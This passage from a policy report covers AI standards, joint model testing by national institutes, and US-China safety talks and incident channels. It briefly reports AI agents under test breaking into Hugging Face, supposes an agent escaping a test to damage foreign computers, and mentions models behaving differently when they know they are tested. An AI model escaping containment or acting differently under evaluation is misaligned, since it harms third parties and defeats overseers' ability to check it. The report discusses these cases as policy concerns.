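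For most companies, the transatlantic split matters more than anything China does in SC 42. A Canadian firm that sells hiring software, for example, may satisfy its American customers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To sell in the EU after December 2027, it will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements, and the easiest way will be to follow EN 18286 and the other European standards, if they are ready. The EU can keep the firm out of 27 countries if it doesn't comply, whereas China has only one vote in SC 42 and can't impose any of these requirements on it.

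The two sides could reduce the cost without settling the argument. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body, describes how companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map it to their duties under the AI Act. If European auditors accepted existing certificates for the parts that overlap, they would only have to check the rest. A wider settlement will take longer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels is looking to a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections are over.

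### Testing models together

The European standards deal with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, more than with frontier models. Governments that want to know what a frontier model can do have to test it, and they will trust one another's results only if they test in similar ways.

If a model solves a given hacking task on 30% of its attempts, a British team that allows one attempt per task would report a score of about 30%. A Japanese team that allows three independent attempts and counts any success would report about 66%, since 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. Both scores would be correct, but a minister comparing them might think the model had become twice as dangerous.

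The national institutes that run such tests formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement (the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024)) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The members have published three joint exercises:

| Exercise | What they tested | What they learned |
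|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models, with over 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated grading |
| July 2025 | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Graders should read an agent's steps as well as its final result |

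The third joint testing exercise was mainly about how to test agents, so it is a poor guide to which agents are safest. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists every founding member except the United States as a participant.

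The United States hosted the next meeting, in San Diego that December, where members dropped "safety" from the group's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The founding statement had promised both to study AI's risks and to suggest solutions. Narrowing that purpose is a loss, but it probably helped keep the United States involved. Even so, NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

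UK AISI reported that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed in San Diego on the main principles of a good test, but not on how to test a whole AI system, meaning the model together with its tools and safeguards. They continued the work in Seoul and in July 2026 published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which includes steps for running a test, tracking the results and finding errors in the test itself. A shared rule on how many attempts to allow would remove the difference between the British and Japanese scores.

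The guidance is voluntary, and the network can't force a developer to hand over a model. Testing a model also doesn't give a member the right to use it, as Britain learned when it lost access to Fable 5.

### A common front or an open committee

Allies could agree on their positions before each SC 42 vote, or take their standards work to a body without China. They have the strongest reason to act together on surveillance. A facial recognition standard that includes a field for ethnicity would make it easier for any buyer to sort people by ethnicity, and countries that import such systems often adopt the standards that come with them. Allies could block such a standard by voting together, since European countries alone probably have the 13 votes needed.

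Leaving China out altogether would achieve less. Chinese companies would still write standards and sell products that follow them, and companies in member countries would have to build two versions or lose customers. China has also said it wants to use common standards, and in 2021 it set a target of adopting more than 85% of international standards into its national ones.

Avoiding Chinese engineers has already reduced American participation in standards work. After the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, American companies feared that discussing technology in a meeting with Huawei staff might break the law. Some of their engineers stayed silent or skipped meetings, while Huawei kept attending. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took until June 2020 to publish a rule that allowed Americans to share certain technology for standards work, and it had to widen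 the rule in 2022.

A detailed method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid could help someone do it, so the network of institutes is a better place than SC 42 to develop tests for dangerous abilities. Any exchange with China on these tests belongs in separate talks on AI risk. General testing methods, such as how many attempts to allow and how to report uncertainty, carry little danger. The institutes could develop them together and then submit them to SC 42, which is already drafting a series of standards on testing AI. Chinese experts could object to them there, but Chinese developers would also be more likely to publish scores that can be compared with those of other developers.

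## Cooperating on safety with states outside the coalition

A coalition that wants to stay ahead of China also needs some Chinese cooperation against pathogens and other shared dangers. For example, an AI agent that escaped from a test in California could damage computers in Shanghai. Governments need some trust to talk about such dangers, and a coalition formed to outcompete China may destroy that trust.

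### How a bloc could make AI less safe

Critics have four worries. If Chinese leaders think the coalition wants lasting dominance, Chinese developers may skip tests to catch up, and the coalition's developers may do the same. Chinese officials may also suspect that any proposal to slow down is a trick to preserve the American lead. In a dispute, either side may close the channels it would use to warn the other about an accident. Finally, the two blocs may write separate rules. Chan and Alden, of the LSE's foreign policy think tank, see this risk in competing G7 and Chinese-led regimes.

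In *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente proposal, MIT physicist Max Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He reasons that developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it. If the democracies race, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners.

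Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards in its own interest, allow any AI that meets them, and hold back AGI until its developers can show that they control it. Regulators would ask for numerical estimates of risk, as they do for jet engines, which have a less than 0.0001% chance of failing in any given hour. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they could align them and press other countries to follow.

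This plan requires little trust at first, because each country would be acting in its own interest. But a country that held back while its rival secretly kept building could lose a great deal. Also, nobody yet knows how to calculate a failure rate for AGI.

Supporters of a coalition reply that a lead leaves time for caution. A developer seven months ahead can spend almost that long on extra tests and still finish first. Supporters also expect China to offer better terms to a united group than to governments negotiating alone, as Japan did over minerals. And allies can agree on limits among themselves before inviting others. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and China and France joined in 1992. That precedent is encouraging, but a 24-year delay would be far too long for AI.

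### What each side would have to show

The two sides disagree partly about which outcome is worse. Suppose that rushed development has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophic loss of control, and careful development a 5% chance. Suppose also that the coalition has a 90% chance of finishing first if it and China work at the same pace, but only 60% if it is careful while China rushes.

| Who is careful | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that China finishes first without one |
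|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 8% |
| Only the coalition | 11% | 32% |
| Both | 5% | 9.5% |

If the coalition is careful alone, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 24 points. This is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be less than 9/24, or about 38%, as bad as a catastrophe. People who accept the same odds could therefore disagree about caution, with those who mainly fear permanent dictatorship rejecting it and those who mainly fear losing control of AI supporting it.

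The coalition and China would probably both prefer the last row. But China could raise its chance of finishing first from 10% to 40% by secretly rushing, so the coalition would need some way to check whether it was.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what evidence would help. Critics would have to show that coalition measures made China less careful or less willing to talk, and supporters that countries with a lead use it to work on safety.

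So far, the United States has used little of its lead to slow down. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and rules out mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The suspension of Anthropic's best models that month lasted 18 days. Both periods are short compared with a lead of six to nine months. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is not an argument for using it to slow down.

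### From Bletchley to Shanghai

The evidence on China's willingness to talk is more encouraging. China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, two weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls. It signed a declaration calling for a global approach to AI's risks, as did the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. China's leaders have repeatedly praised the summit since, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But the declaration didn't require its signatories to limit anything, so China gave up very little by signing it.

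China also sent a delegation to the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025 it signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. France and many other democracies signed alongside China, so the disagreement was not between democracies and other states. Governments' interest in regulation had faded by the time of the Paris summit, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

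In July 2026 the UN held a dialogue on AI in Geneva that was open to all 193 members, but the United States sent only working-level officials. Before the meeting, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for their priorities. Governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If a coalition offers poorer countries safety rules without computers or training, few may therefore accept. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

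China made its own offer in Shanghai later that month, when 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. Participants in a Brookings forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. Several also feared that the organization and Pax Silica would together push countries into two camps.

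Pax Silica can't have caused China to propose its organisation, because the United States launched Pax Silica five months after the proposal. The American chip controls were almost three years old when China made the proposal and may have contributed to it, but China also had other reasons to want an institution of its own.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments resumed talks on AI safety while they were still arguing about chips.

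| 2026 meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a new round of safety talks |
| New York, September | First talks, and a proposal for alerts about incidents that threaten national security |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Calls for human control, and an American account of an understanding on military AI |

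Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued US-China AI talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is a good reason to talk even to a government one doesn't trust, though China can learn about the United States in the same way.

The Washington agreement is the firmest of these results because both governments published it in nearly identical words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" for AI. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

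Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It quotes a more general statement by Xi that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

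These accounts are compatible, but the evidence for the military understanding comes from Bessent's interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described one. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A planner should therefore count on the dialogue and the alert channel, and treat the rest as a statement of intent.

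The United States had filed its new rule on remote access to chips three days before the meeting, and signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before that. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. This counts against the claim that export controls or coalitions by themselves end safety talks, although analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs would test the improvement in relations.

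China has broken off talks with the United States over Taiwan before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A coalition that gives Taiwan a larger public role should expect China to threaten talks on AI too.

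### Arms control in the CoCom years

During the Cold War, withholding technology from a rival did not rule out working with it to reduce shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated throughout the years when CoCom restricted Western exports. They set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, agreed on limits to long-range missiles in 1972, and banned a class of shorter-range missiles in December 1987, months after the Toshiba scandal became public.

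However, a lead did not reliably produce agreements. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control. The test ban came when the United States had several times as many warheads, and the missile limits came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. These cases support neither the view that rivals give in to a strong coalition nor the view that they negotiate only as equals.

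The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked partly because it covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they could not detect reliably. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise start with what outsiders can see. Satellites can show the construction of a very large data centre, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Neither satellites nor tests of public models can show what a developer is training inside an existing building, so a limit on training would require inspectors or monitoring equipment.

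### Keeping a channel open

The simplest precaution is to keep safety talks separate from trade talks. Chinese and American teams held September's AI talks during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent is involved in both. If different officials ran the AI talks on a fixed schedule, the talks would be less likely to be cancelled over a tariff dispute. But either government could still link the two, and separating them means giving up chip sales as a way to persuade China to accept inspections.

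Incident reports would be useful even if the two sides agreed on nothing else. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. Chatham House (2026) recommends back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", along with networks of experts.

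A government that sends an alert reveals to its rival what has gone wrong and perhaps how to exploit it. A government could also pass off a real attack as an accident. Companies hold most of the information about failures, so a government might learn of one too late for an alert to help. The two sides could reduce these problems by defining a narrow trigger for alerts, such as an AI system that escapes a test and reaches computers in the other country, and by requiring their companies to report such cases within hours. The United States should also pass alerts on to its allies, since the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

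The two sides could also share general test methods, such as ways to tell whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But sharing a method doesn't prove that the other side used it or reported the results honestly.

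Middle powers could help the coalition and China cooperate on safety. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that such countries could evaluate models and verify agreements as neutral parties. An inspector could check a data centre's records and tell the other side only whether the data centre had kept to a limit. However, few countries with the necessary skills are neutral. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and depends on American chips, so China might accept it as a host for meetings but not as an inspector. Two inspectors, one acceptable to each side, would be more credible, though both governments would still worry about spying.

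A coalition could also offer membership, chips or access to models in return for safety commitments, as Amodei and O'Keefe propose. As O'Keefe acknowledged, a country could take the chips and then leave. China would have reason to doubt the offer because American chip rules have changed so often. The United States could also hardly demand mandatory testing from China while its own scheme is voluntary.

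The offer is more promising for countries such as Kenya or Brazil. A coalition could give them computing time and training if they report incidents and test the systems they buy. The coalition would also have to let them stay in China's organisation, which the State Department's draft letter on exclusive membership would discourage.

### Britain's G20 year

Britain can try some of this when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The government wants to agree on common safeguards there before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead efforts to prevent a loss of control over AI, but needs the support of the United States and China.

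The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it, as do India, Brazil and other large countries outside the Western groups. But it works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions. Trump's opposition to global rules could block any agreement that binds developers, and Britain has little leverage over either the United States or China. If Britain waited for an international agreement, it would also be asking others to accept rules it has not adopted itself.

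A common definition of a serious AI incident would be a more realistic goal. The United States and China have already agreed to warn each other, so Britain could ask them to share those warnings with the other G20 members. That would bring allies and outsiders into one system without requiring anyone to give up export controls, and Trump could accept it without agreeing to regulation of American companies.
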